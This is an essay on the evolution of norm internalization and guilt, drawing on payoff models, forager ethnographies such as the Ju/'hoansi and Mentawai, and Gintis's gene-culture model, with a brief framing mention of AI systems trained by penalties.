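# How norm internalization may have evolved under constant social sanction, and whether it would appear in agents without lasting reputations

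## What it means to internalize a norm and why it needs explaining

A person internalizes a norm when they come to value following it for its own sake, and so keep following it even when they expect no outside penalty. A norm is a shared rule of conduct whose violation other people disapprove of or penalize. Examples include rules against theft and promise-breaking, and rules about how close to stand in conversation. All cultures have norms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), though their content varies widely. One family of evolutionary explanations traces inner commitment and guilt to life in small groups, where neighbours usually noticed misconduct and remembered it. Those explanations now bear on AI systems too, because developers train these systems by penalizing misconduct, but the systems may have no lasting reputation.

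Suppose a forager, alone and far from camp, finds a nest full of honey. Her group expects its members to bring such finds home and share them. She is hungry, and she could probably eat it all without anybody knowing. She might still carry the honey back, for any of three reasons. She might fear that someone will smell it on her breath. She might have carried food home every day since childhood and do it without thinking. Or she might value sharing and feel bad about eating alone.

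Nobody back at camp could tell the foragers apart, and researchers have much the same trouble, because people often comply for several reasons at once and the leading motive is hard to see from outside. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a book chapter on voluntary compliance, gives this as a reason for settling on a looser definition, compliance without state coercion. Changing the foragers' circumstances would show the difference between them. If the fearful one became certain that nobody would find out, she would eat the honey. She is a conditional cheater, an agent that follows a norm only when it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a similar driver, who loves speed but stays under 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket. She accelerates as soon as the limit rises to 80, or when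 she knows that there are no police on the road. Kelly would call the speed limit an incentivized norm for her, rather than an internalized one.

Habit is harder to tell from internalization. Kelly thinks that internalized norms mostly work automatically, so a person often has to hold herself back to avoid acting on them. But if the forager shared merely out of habit, she would feel no guilt if she absent-mindedly ate the honey one day, and no urge to scold someone else for doing so. In Sripada and Stich's 2007 model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length, people who have internalized a norm want both to comply with it and to punish others who don't. Valuing a norm does not guarantee obedience. A diner may feel that he should leave a 20 percent tip and still not leave one.

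Only the third forager has an inner sanction. Outer sanctions are the costs that other people impose for a breach, from criticism and gossip to exclusion or violence. Inner sanctions come from the offender's own mind, and they include shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem, according to a definition by the economist Herbert Gintis that Kelly quotes. Guilt is a painful response to one's own wrongdoing. O'Connor points out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* that people who expect to feel guilty hold back from the act, and people who do feel guilty try to make repairs. Shame is about the whole person more than the act, and usually about how others see her. A guilty forager wants to replace the honey, while an ashamed one wants nobody to look at her. Guilt is therefore the better candidate for explaining why people behave well when nobody is watching.

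### Why the conditional cheater should win

But the fearful forager appears to have the better strategy. If g is the gain from a breach, q the chance that somebody sees it, and L the loss if somebody does, all in units of reproductive success, then cheating is beneficial on average when g is greater than q times L. With g = 1 and L = 5, it is beneficial whenever q is below 0.2. Lasting reputational stakes are consequences of conduct that follow the same agent into its later dealings, and they lower this threshold. If a witnessed breach also forfeits future cooperation worth 20 units, L rises to 25 and cheating is beneficial only when q is below 0.04.

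| Chance that someone sees the breach (q) | Average net gain from cheating, L = 5 | Average net gain from cheating, L = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −4.00 |
| 0.50 | −1.50 | −11.50 |

A conditional cheater cheats only in the rows where cheating has a positive payoff, while an internalizer never cheats and gets zero in every row. On these payoffs, the conditional cheater never does worse than the internalizer, and it does better once it has a single safe opportunity to cheat.

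The extra 20 units shrink the range of situations in which the two agents act differently, but they never put the internalizer ahead. If every breach had at least a 1 in 25 chance of being discovered, the conditional cheater would never gain by cheating, and the two would earn exactly the same. Constant sanction can therefore remove the cheater's advantage, but by itself it does not explain why selection would favour a conscience over skill at spotting witnesses.

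Something else has to favour internalization, and one candidate is the disadvantage of calculating. An agent that weighs each temptation can misjudge q. With L at 25, an agent that puts the chance of discovery at 0.02 when it is really 0.10 expects to gain half a unit but loses one and a half on average. Weighing also takes time and attention. Suppose 2 in every 100 temptations are safe and worth 0.75 units each, and weighing any temptation uses up 0.02 units. The conditional cheater gains 1.5 units but loses 2 to weighing, so the internalizer ends up half a unit ahead. These numbers are invented, but they show that the internalizer's advantage depends on safe temptations being rare. If there were twice as many, the cheater would come out ahead. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, report that theorists think internalization saves people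 this sort of calculation and protects them from temptation, but makes their behaviour less flexible.

Gintis instead argued that people can acquire costly norms along with useful ones because the same disposition leads them to acquire both. Modellers of guilt have treated it as an inner penalty or as a signal to partners. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016) suggests that proneness to guilt may benefit the person who has it, or may be bad for that person and good for the group.

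### Where the reputation idea came from

In his 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed a function for guilt. Two individuals can both benefit from trading favours if helping takes little from the giver and brings the receiver a lot, and if they are likely to meet again. But each is also tempted to take without giving back. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two cooperators earn 3 euros each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If the game is played only once, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In a long relationship, a partner who notices the cheating can withdraw all future help. Trivers suggested that guilt moves the cheater to make amends and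 behave better afterwards, which saves a relationship worth more than the stolen favour. On this account, the penalty comes from one partner, and guilt is useful mainly when that partner has found out or is likely to.

In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), the zoologist Richard Alexander argued that human morality rests largely on indirect reciprocity, in which people give or withhold help according to how the recipient has treated third parties. On this account, the forager who eats the honey risks her standing with everyone who hears of it, so a figure like the 20 units above seems more reasonable. Nowak and Sigmund later showed, in work that Milinski reviews, that cooperation can evolve this way if each individual has a score that rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse, and if people help only those with positive scores. Wedekind and Milinski tested the idea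 with eight groups of ten Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms and knew that the person they helped could not pay them back. A donor could give up 2 francs so that another player received 4. In seven of the eight groups, the players who received money had on average been more generous than those who received none.

People also behave differently depending on whether their reputation will follow them. Semmann and colleagues gave each player two pseudonyms to use in a game about contributing to a common pool. One would carry over into a second game, where others could reward the player, and the other would not. Players knew which pseudonym they were using in every round. Half of the twenty groups started with the pseudonym that carried over and half with the other. Players contributed much more under the one that carried over, as a conditional cheater would.

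But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also routinely cooperate in one-shot anonymous games, where strangers interact once and cannot learn who did what, even after the experimenter has made the anonymity explicit. A purely strategic concern for reputation explains the two-name experiment but not this cooperation. To explain both, a reputation theory has to include the claim that a long history of being watched shaped the human mind in a way that still affects behavior when nobody is watching.

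### Three questions under one name

The question "Why do people internalize norms?" can mean why the capacity evolved, how a person acquires a particular norm, or whether the norm persists once sanctions stop. The literature often conflates these questions, and evidence on one can easily be mistaken for evidence on another.

The capacity to internalize norms is distinct from the norms people acquire through it. In Sripada and Stich's model, one inborn mechanism picks up cues that a norm exists and infers what it requires, and another stores the rule and generates the motive to follow and enforce it. The rules come from the local group. That would explain why every society has norms but their content varies so much. In one comparison cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some groups work together only when they fight or fish, but their neighbours a little way down the river do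 so only to build houses and hold rituals. Tomasello (2025), in *Children's developing understanding of social norms*, likewise holds that children everywhere seem to be born with the same basic norm psychology. Colombo (2013), in *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, argues that if selection acts mainly on how people learn and decide, and much less on what they learn, they will sometimes pick up norms that are irrational or even immoral. Whether a particular norm is harmful or helpful is therefore poor evidence about whether the capacity is useful.

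Most accounts of the capacity appeal to gene-culture coevolution, the process in which genes and learned traditions shape the selection pressures on each other. Once groups had norms, people who learned them quickly fared better, so genes that aided this learning spread, and groups of better learners could sustain more norms. Whether policing misconduct started this process is not settled. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed that core parts of norm psychology first evolved for passing on craft skills such as toolmaking. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, goes further and disputes that humans genetically inherit any mechanisms specialized for norms. In her view, people's actions create the mental processes for understanding and applying rules anew in each generation. If she is right, an account of how the capacity arose should focus mostly on culture and social learning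 rather than ancestral selection on genes for conscience.

How long a norm persists is a separate question. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that people absorb norms in childhood and then experience them as personal needs, so norms change slowly. According to social identity theory, the main rival that Kish Bar-On and Lamm discuss, people follow norms to confirm that they belong to a group. The anthropologist Francesca Cancian supported that view with evidence that people change their norms very quickly when they join a group with different ones. Both could be true of the same forager. She might leave the honey untouched through years of solitary trips, then drop the rule within a month of marrying into another camp. Her behavior on those trips would show that the norm survives without witnesses, but it would not explain why her ancestors evolved the ability to acquire it.

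### A basic drive, or one built from other motives

Researchers also disagree about what kind of motive an internalized norm involves. Kelly describes four positions without choosing between them. Norms may motivate people through basic emotions such as anger, disgust or shame. The motive may instead come from a wider set of psychological components, including desires and young children's readiness to imitate. A third possibility is that norms and emotions are both built from simple pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Finally, the motive to follow norms may itself be basic, not assembled from anything else. Kelly thinks nobody has yet made a convincing case for a basic normative drive, but nobody has ruled one out either. A defender could look for forerunners in other animals or try to eliminate every other source of the motive one at a time. The first approach is difficult because most researchers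 regard the full set of norm-related behaviours as uniquely human.

How much a theory of ancestral sanction has to explain depends on whether the motive to follow norms is a dedicated drive or a composite. A dedicated drive requires a history of selection for that drive in particular. A good social learner might build a composite motive from general-purpose parts, in which case sanctions might have most of their effect within a single lifetime.

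Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, offer the most detailed account of the composite sort. They start from the premises that the brain works by prediction, that prediction errors use energy, and that organisms act ahead of time to avoid using it. The human brain accounts for about 20 percent of the body's energy use, against roughly 9 percent in chimpanzees and 5 percent in rats, so the savings could be considerable. When people violate others' expectations, the others' behaviour becomes harder for them to predict. Conforming keeps their social world predictable, so living in it takes less energy. Over time they learn to feel anxious about violating an expectation, and that anxiety is the sense of should. For example, it keeps people in their seats through a lecture when they would like to go to the restroom.

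Theriault and colleagues distinguish this feeling from both the pursuit of reputation and moral obligation. They use "moral obligation" for what comes from an internalized personal value, which can set a person against what others expect, as when she tells a painful truth. Their account therefore adds a fourth forager, who brings the honey home because the camp expects it, with no thought of praise or blame. They suggest that prosocial behaviour can be adaptive without the long-term returns of reciprocity, because a predictable social environment has immediate benefits. If so, punishment and reputation could have played a much smaller role in the evolution of conformity than Trivers or Alexander supposed.

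Researchers are still proposing rival accounts of the motive for following norms. In *Intrinsically motivated norm compliance and the sense of obligation*, Michael and Tummolini (2025) propose an explanation that combines basic psychological needs with reinforcement learning. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that a single mechanism produces all normative behaviour. Leibo, Levine and colleagues wrote in *I Know I Should*, their summary of a 2025 symposium, that it was still unclear whether competence with norms comes from general learning or from mechanisms dedicated to norms.

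The unobserved honey is a hard case for the energy-saving theory. If nobody ever learns that the nest was there, nobody's behaviour becomes less predictable, and the forager avoids the extra energy use that was supposed to keep her honest. Her learned anxiety might still carry over to such occasions, though it would then depend on past experience. Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, regard the sense of should as intrinsically fragile when it is based on a wish to reduce uncertainty. Theriault, writing later as Theriault-Brown in *Our brains use morality to save energy*, argues that moral feelings make people's behaviour predictable to themselves as well as to others. That would give the lone forager some reason to leave the honey alone, though it is unclear whether the energy saved could outweigh the value of the honey.

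## How constant social sanction was in small groups

People can notice misconduct without penalizing it, though reputation accounts of conscience assume that ancestral groups usually did both. Singh and Garfield (2022) describe a dispute among the Mentawai, who farm, hunt and raise pigs in the rainforest of Siberut Island, Indonesia. A man they call Alei Manai paid his great-uncle to find him a pig. After killing it and sharing out the meat, he began to suspect that his great-uncle had stolen the pig from him. He complained publicly, and the complaints probably reached the older man. When the two talked it over, with neighbours listening, the great-uncle offered to deny the theft in a ritual that is supposed to kill liars. Alei Manai let the matter drop because they were the only two members of their clan in the community and he did not want a rift.

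Nobody proved the theft, and the suspect was not punished, though many people probably heard about it. Theories of conscience differ in what they require to happen after an offense. Trivers's theory requires only that the wronged partner find out, while Alexander's indirect reciprocity requires the news to reach third parties. Models in which groups punish free riders (people who share in a group benefit without helping to produce it), such as Gavrilets and Richerson's, require someone to impose a penalty. Evidence that foragers gossiped constantly would therefore support Alexander's theory, but it would not show that they punished anyone.

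### Boehm's survey of executions

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made the fullest case that early human bands punished heavily, in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) and *Moral Origins* (2012). *The moral consequences of social selection* (Boehm, 2014) sets out his account. The apes from which humans descend lived in dominance hierarchies, but subordinates sometimes ganged up on a dominant individual. About 250,000 years ago, people in Africa began regularly hunting medium-sized animals such as antelope. An antelope, unlike an elephant, could not feed everyone if the strongest males ate first, so bands had to stop them from taking too much. People also had weapons, which made bullying dangerous for the bully. Bands came to use criticism, shaming, exclusion and killing against bullies, thieves and cheats. In an earlier essay, Boehm compared such a band to a political coalition that watches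 its own members. He argues that conscience spread because people who could restrain themselves avoided these penalties and left more descendants.

Boehm surveyed ethnographies of 50 foraging societies to find out what bands punished most severely. He chose the kind he thinks predominated in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. In 24 of the 50 societies, ethnographers had reported that a group killed someone for a moral offence. Of the 45 reports, 21 were for intimidating the group, six for sexual offences, five for breaking taboos in ways that supposedly endangered everyone, one for theft and one for cheating over meat. The other 11 were for miscellaneous or unspecified offences. Boehm also looked at milder penalties in ten of the societies. All ten punished theft, but only about half punished lying and cheating. He concludes that foragers mostly dealt with cheats by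 avoiding them.

These figures show that foragers in many places were willing to kill, but not how often they did. The ethnographies cover roughly a century and leave a great deal out, so Boehm predicts that ten thousand years of records would show every such society executing bullies. He may be right, but a society that killed one bully every few generations would also fit his prediction. Killing that rarely might select against extreme bullies without much affecting a forager who eats honey alone. Sorcery is a further complication, because it accounts for 11 of the 21 reports of intimidation, and following the rules does not reliably protect against an accusation of sorcery.

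It is also unclear what kind of mind the executions would favour. Following Alexander, Boehm describes the conscience as a mechanism that makes people keep to the rules "except when one will profit by breaking them". A person with such a conscience is close to a conditional cheater who feels shame. Boehm also thinks conscience lets people internalize values such as generosity, but the threat of execution would favour cautious people as much as virtuous ones.

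### Criticism in Ju/'hoansi camps

Most sanctions are much milder than execution. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) examines the everyday kind, using 308 conversations from Wiessner's field notes on the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. She recorded 152 in Botswana in 1974, when hunting and gathering provided at least 90 percent of people's subsistence, and 156 in Namibia in 1996 and 1997, when people lived in permanent villages. She worked in blocks of three or four hours, taking notes on every conversation with more than three people present, however trivial, except when people were drunk. She noted who criticized whom, for what, and who joined in, then followed the outcome over the next days, weeks or months.

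More than half of the conversations (171) contained criticism. Only 22 contained praise, and one of those praised someone for generosity. In 69 percent of the critical conversations the offender was present or within earshot, and in another 21 percent close relatives were there and would clearly pass the message on. Mocking and joking made up 22 percent of the cases, outright complaints 41 percent and harsh criticism 35 percent. The remaining 2 percent included violence.

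| What followed the criticism | One critic | Three or more critics |
|---|---|---|
| The target heard it and made no visible response | 27 | 39 |
| Group opinion rallied against the target | 0 | 44 |
| The target took or considered corrective action | 4 | 18 |
| Others told the critics to stop | 4 | 8 |
| The target argued back | 6 | 2 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 |
| People refused to interact or share | 0 | 5 |
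| Violence | 1 | 4 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **43** | **128** |

Wiessner estimates that only a third of the complaints that met with silence changed anyone's behaviour. By that estimate, and counting the 22 cases of corrective action, criticism led people to change, or at least consider it, about a quarter of the time. Even when criticism was only verbal, someone who had complained harshly was unlikely to share food with the target or help them until the anger passed. If it did not pass, part of the camp might move away.

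The Ju/'hoansi seldom scolded free riders. Only five of the 32 cases involving stinginess, greed or laziness were about low effort, even though every camp had capable people who produced far less than others. These people had lower standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. Boehm describes something similar among the Aché, South American foragers studied by the anthropologist Michael Gurven. When a household head fell ill or was hurt, people gave more help if he was known for being generous than if he had been well off and stingy. This is good evidence for Alexander's theory, because people lost help and partners without anyone having to punish them.

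However, a single breach seems to have done little lasting damage. According to Wiessner, punishment did not hurt a person's reputation unless the deed was atrocious. The Ju/'hoansi criticized their most respected members about twice as often as average ones, and those members kept their good names. One of the area's best hunters went into exile in nearby hills after people accused him of incest, but by 1996 he was a respected member of the community again. In another village, people spent months complaining about how much tea and sugar an ageing leader secretly consumed. Each time his standing was about to reach a new low, he killed a large animal and shared it, or performed brilliantly for tourists, and recovered his influence. So losing 20 units of future cooperation, as in the earlier example, is a more plausible result of a long record of stinginess than of one secret meal.

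The complaints about tea suggest that it was hard to keep secrets in a Ju/'hoansi village. But Wiessner counted conversations, not breaches, so her figures don't show how likely a breach was to be discovered. One breach could lead to several conversations, and an unnoticed one would lead to none. Only one case of theft came up during the study, which could mean that theft was rare or that thieves were good at avoiding detection. People also criticized the innocent. In about 6 percent of cases, the Ju/'hoansi themselves blamed the complaint on jealousy and told the complainer to be quiet.

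### Who does the punishing

If the forager took the honey from nobody in particular, no single victim can retaliate, so somebody else has to punish her for the group's sake. Researchers call this third-party punishment and disagree about how common it is in small societies.

*More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2008) compared 12 societies using an anonymous game for three players. The first player divides a day's wage with the second, who has no say. The third player has half a day's wage and can give up a tenth of a day's wage to make the first lose three tenths. Before hearing the actual offer, the third player chooses which possible offers to punish. The table shows the average lowest offer that third players left unpunished, so higher figures mean more punishment.

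| Society | Main livelihood | People in local group | Lowest unpunished offer (% of stake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | Foraging | 33 | 5.65 |
| Shuar | Horticulture | 100 | 19.33 |
| Yasawa | Horticulture | 104 | 5.00 |
| Sursurunga | Horticulture | 215 | 10.31 |
| Tsimane | Horticulture and foraging | 230 | 3.91 |
| Au | Horticulture and foraging | 242 | 30.67 |
| Isanga | Agriculture | 1,500 | 31.00 |
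| Sanquianga | Fishing | 1,900 | 23.87 |
| Samburu | Herding | 2,000 | 18.93 |
| Maragoli | Agriculture | 3,067 | 33.04 |
| Gusii | Agriculture | 3,580 | 41.00 |
| Accra | Wage work | 2,000,000 | 26.15 |

Larger societies punished more, with a correlation of about 0.7 between group-size rank and the lowest unpunished offer. The Hadza figure falls to zero if one leaves out several players who probably misunderstood the game. Marlowe and colleagues think that retaliation by victims may be enough to explain cooperation in many small societies, and that bystanders become more important as anonymity makes cheating easier. They note that the Shuar and the Au, who punished more than their size would suggest, had a fairly recent history of warfare. Only one of the 12 societies lived purely by foraging, though, and players could not earn a good reputation by punishing. The Hadza may punish more readily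 when their neighbours can see them.

In many experiments, people pay to punish free riders. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, reviewed the evidence in 2012 and found little sign that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. He cited Wiessner's observation that the Ju/'hoansi ignored shirkers more often than they scolded them. Singh and Garfield's later study of the Mentawai separated retaliation by victims from punishment by bystanders, which Guala's review had not done.

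Singh and Garfield collected 444 cases of wrongdoing, mainly by interviewing 95 people, and kept the 302 with reliable details. In 249 of these, the offender paid *tulou*, a penalty owed to the victim. Only the victim, the victim's spouse or close relatives on the father's side demanded it. Four offenders refused to pay, and the victims or their immediate families seized property from them. No bystander punished anyone, and outsiders who got involved usually acted as mediators. About half of the cases with information on mediation had a mediator, and roughly three quarters of the mediators without a government post belonged to neither side's clan.

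In 51 of 298 cases, nobody paid. Payment was less likely within a clan than between clans, which Singh and Garfield take as a sign that the Mentawai use *tulou* to repair relationships that might otherwise break down. They admit that relatives may just be reluctant to make each other pay. They also could not measure whether people thought less of an offender afterwards, so Alexander's kind of penalty could have been common without appearing in their data. Most of their cases were private wrongs such as theft and adultery. Breaches of food-sharing norms, the closest match to the forager's honey, almost never led to *tulou*.

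A larger and newer comparison found third-party punishment to be widespread, which seems to contradict the sceptics, but bystanders in a foraging band could still have left most offences unpunished. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded about four thousand ethnographic passages on 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. They found third-party punishment in 94 percent of the societies and punishment by victims in 67 percent. But a society needed only two confirmed passages to count, and the main category of third-party punishment included courts and other institutions as well as neighbours. That category was also more common where labour was more specialized and politics more centralized.

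The kind of punishment varies too. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, searched one ethnographic document for each of 131 societies for punishments of adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of food and religious norms. Physical punishment appeared in 38 percent of the documents, material penalties in 35 percent, execution in 34 percent and damage to reputation in 25 percent. Reputational punishment appeared more often in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food, a description that fits most mobile foragers. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would have more to lose where there was hierarchy and stored food. The percentages are probably too low, because a document that did not mention a punishment counted as having no evidence of it, and longer documents contained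 more evidence of all four kinds.

Punishment may be rare because the threat of it works. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition* (2025) makes this point about gossip, mockery and complaints, which may do the offender little harm but signal that worse could follow. Yet the same study found that social policing does not maintain the customary way the Derung, a people of southwest China, divide a shared harvest. They keep to it because they want to follow tradition, even when it goes against their material interests. Widespread compliance is therefore weak evidence that anyone is enforcing a rule.

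### From recent foragers to the Pleistocene

Recent foragers are an imperfect guide to Pleistocene ones. The Ju/'hoansi had been in regular contact with herders since at least the 1930s, and in 1974 some were hunting on horseback and selling crafts. By the 1990s, foraging provided only about 30 percent of their subsistence. Wiessner found that patterns of punishment were remarkably similar in both periods, which suggests they could survive a major economic change. But these patterns broke down as alcohol spread between 1993 and 2003, when homicides rose enormously and offenders often faced few consequences.

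Boehm chose the societies in his sample because they resembled his picture of Pleistocene life, so the sample cannot be used to test whether that picture is right. *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki, 2022) reviews research that challenges the assumption that humans lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands until 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. If many people lived in larger or more hierarchical groups, a powerful man might have had less to fear from his neighbours, and an ordinary thief might more easily have gone unrecognized.

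Even in the standard picture, people moved around a lot. Boehm notes that forager families often change bands and that most members of a band are not close kin, which he uses to argue that selection acted on individuals rather than on whole bands. Mobility also gives an offender somewhere to go. The Ju/'hoansi had exchange partners within a radius of about 150 kilometres and could stay with them when life at home became difficult. According to Wiessner, news of criticism did not usually spread far beyond the camp unless it concerned violence or sexual misconduct, or made a good story about a drunk or a big shot. An offender who moved might therefore leave behind a reputation for stealing honey, though probably not one for killing.

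However, moving did not usually mean living among strangers. Ju/'hoansi travellers relied on relatives and exchange partners, who already knew something about them. Visitors were present for about a third of the criticism Wiessner recorded, and they were nearly always siblings, parents or children of people in the camp. Visitors from other ethnic groups were present in only three cases. These figures come from conversations in camp, so they cannot show how often foragers met strangers while travelling. This gap is a bigger problem for theories that treat cooperation as a default people learn where they meet repeatedly.

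### How much constancy the record supports

Frequent mild disapproval could have discouraged cheating even where serious punishment was rare. Suppose that neighbours notice eight in every ten breaches and impose a serious penalty for one in 20 of those they notice. The chance of a serious penalty is then 0.04. With the earlier figures of one unit gained from a breach and 25 lost to a serious penalty, the offender breaks even on average. If the offender also loses half a unit of goodwill each time a breach is noticed, the average result is a loss of 0.4 units per breach.

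In the Ju/'hoansi camps, people watched each other closely and criticized each other often, but most criticism led to no visible penalty. This supports theories based on reputation more than theories that require regular punishment, although a reputation for stinginess apparently took more than one lapse to earn. The evidence is weakest for what people did alone, because nobody has measured how often foragers could expect to get away with an offence out of sight of camp.

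## Gintis's model: costly norms acquired along with useful ones

If foragers could often break rules out of sight of camp, fear of getting caught cannot fully explain why they kept them. Perhaps people depend so heavily on learning from others that they pick up some rules that are bad for them along with the ones that help. The computer scientist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), called this readiness to accept teaching "docility". Most people avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one, and they lack the time and knowledge to check everything else they are told. A docile forager learns to share honey much as she learns which berries are poisonous, without working out how each rule will affect her.

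Simon measured gains and losses in numbers of children. He defined altruism as behaviour that leaves the altruist with fewer children and other people with more. Suppose that docility gives a person d extra children on average, but the altruism she learns along with everything else leaves her with c fewer. Altruists help people at random, so docile and unteachable people benefit equally. The docile person therefore has d − c more children than the unteachable one. If d is 0.5 and c is 0.2, she has 0.3 more, though she would have 0.5 more if she could drop the altruism.

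Simon compared c to a tax on the benefits of docility, which a society can keep demanding as long as c stays below d. He thought a society would do best to demand little while docile people are rare, so that their numbers grow quickly, and more later.

This forager would act the same way unobserved. Simon singled out guilt as especially important because it works whether or not anyone detects the breach. In his account, docile people also learn to enforce norms by praising good behaviour and frowning on, shunning or punishing bad behaviour, and he counted that effort as part of their altruism. He conceded that altruists would lose some of their advantage if others could fake good behaviour undetected, and that the mechanism would weaken if people could tell perfectly which rules were for their own good. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a later review of his argument, examines another assumption,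 that social organizations know better than individuals. If they often teach people badly, d shrinks and leaves less room for altruism.

### How a costly norm survives

Gintis (2003) turned Simon's idea into a model of gene-culture coevolution in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*. Everyone has two copies of a gene, one from each parent, and a single copy of one version, the internalizing allele, is enough to let a person absorb norms. This capacity uses physical and mental resources, so it multiplies a carrier's fitness (expected number of offspring) by 1 − u. A useful norm, such as good hygiene or steady work habits, multiplies fitness by 1 + t, and an altruistic norm multiplies it by 1 − s. People without the allele never acquire either norm, and their fitness is 1. The table shows the results for u = 0.05, t = 0.3 and s = 0.05.

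| Person | Fitness | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot internalize norms | 1 | 1.00 |
| Can internalize, but has learned neither norm | 1 − u | 0.95 |
| Has learned only the altruistic norm | (1 − u)(1 − s) | 0.90 |
| Has learned both norms | (1 − u)(1 + t)(1 − s) | 1.17 |
| Has learned only the useful norm | (1 − u)(1 + t) | 1.24 |

As Simon argued, someone who has learned both norms does better than someone who cannot learn norms at all. But they do worse than a neighbour who has learned only the useful one, so it seems that such neighbours should replace them.

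Whether they do depends on how children learn. A child with the allele is equally likely to take after either parent on each norm. Other people then teach the norm to children who did not learn it at home. Gintis uses γ (gamma) for the strength of this teaching. If nearly everyone has the norm, a fraction γ of these children adopt it.

Suppose 1,000 people have dropped the altruistic norm in a population where almost everyone else follows it. Because they avoid its cost, they have about 1,053 children (1,000 divided by 0.95), who would also lack the norm if only their parents taught them. If γ is 0.3, other people teach the norm to 316 of those children, which leaves 737 without it. A generation later there are 543. Teaching removes more people from the group than the extra births add, so altruism is stable whenever γ is greater than s. Gintis derived this condition from a linear approximation,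 then ran many simulations and found no exceptions.

This makes people look too obedient. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, had contrasted the sociologists' view that people internalize altruism through socialization with the economists' habit of treating culture as a set of strategies that spread when they pay. His 2003 model has room for both. People with the allele sometimes meet someone who is doing better and switch to that person's norms, at a rate α (alpha). Dropouts do better than altruists, so copying multiplies their number by 1 + α in each generation. Altruism then survives only if

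α < (γ − s) / (1 − γ).

With s = 0.05 and γ = 0.3, the limit is 0.25 divided by 0.7, or about 0.36. At that rate, copying raises the number of dropouts from the remaining 737 back to 1,000.

A population in which everyone has learned only the useful norm can also be stable. Altruism cannot spread in it when the copying rate α is above (γ − s) / (1 + γ − s), which is 0.20 in this example. If α is between 0.20 and 0.36, altruism lasts where it is already common but cannot spread where it is rare. Both limits depend heavily on γ, as the next table shows for s = 0.05.

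| Non-parental teaching (γ) | Rare altruism spreads if α is below | Common altruism survives if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Gintis expects copying to be a fairly weak force, because people cannot easily tell which norms are altruistic. For instance, many people believe that immoral acts, like poor hygiene, cause disease.

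### Teaching by rumor and shunning

In his conclusion, Gintis claims that the model does not depend on repeated interaction or reputation. Yet his list of non-parental teaching begins with social pressure, such as rumor, shunning and ostracism, before turning to rituals such as prayer and marriage, and then to schools and churches. If γ is zero, the altruistic norm cannot survive any cost, while the useful norm can survive because people who drop it have fewer children. The costly norm therefore depends entirely on non-parental teaching, but Gintis does not estimate how much of that teaching is social pressure. If two thirds of it were, γ would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 in a group that stopped gossiping and shunning, and altruism could then withstand a copying rate of only 0.06.

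Still, shunning in the model is an unusual sanction, because it changes what people value but takes nothing from them. A dropout who resists all the teaching keeps all his extra children. In real life, shunning would also harm people, and if it harmed a dropout enough, keeping the norm would be in his interest.

The teaching also does not require anyone to have a lasting reputation. Neighbours have to notice when a child behaves badly, but they could forget it by the next morning and the child might still learn the lesson. The claim that reputation is unnecessary is therefore reasonable if reputation means a record that follows someone through life, but much less convincing if the claim is that nobody needs to watch, talk or disapprove.

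*Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality* (Gintis, 2011) gives sanctions a more explicit role. Skills such as hunting and preparing food take years to learn and bring a child no immediate benefit, so elders have to impose the lessons. Children who respond to their teachers' rewards and penalties grow up to have more descendants than other children. On this account, evolution favoured sensitivity to sanctions in childhood, and adults kept the values after the sanctions ended.

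It is hard to say whether real social pressure is strong enough, because Gintis did not take γ from data and Wiessner's records of Ju/'hoansi criticism do not supply a figure. She recorded what people did, and a person can give in to criticism without coming to value the norm. Gintis also assumes that people will teach norms, though he admits in a footnote that teaching is a form of altruism, since it usually requires some sacrifice from the teacher and benefits unrelated people. The biologist David Sloan Wilson thinks such sacrifices can be tiny. In a comment published with Henrich (2003), *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, he points out that gossip can ruin a person's reputation at no loss to the gossipers, as long as the person deserves it.

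### How the allele gets started

In the cases discussed so far, nearly everyone already has the internalizing allele. A population in which nobody has it can also be stable, even though internalizers with the useful norm are fitter.

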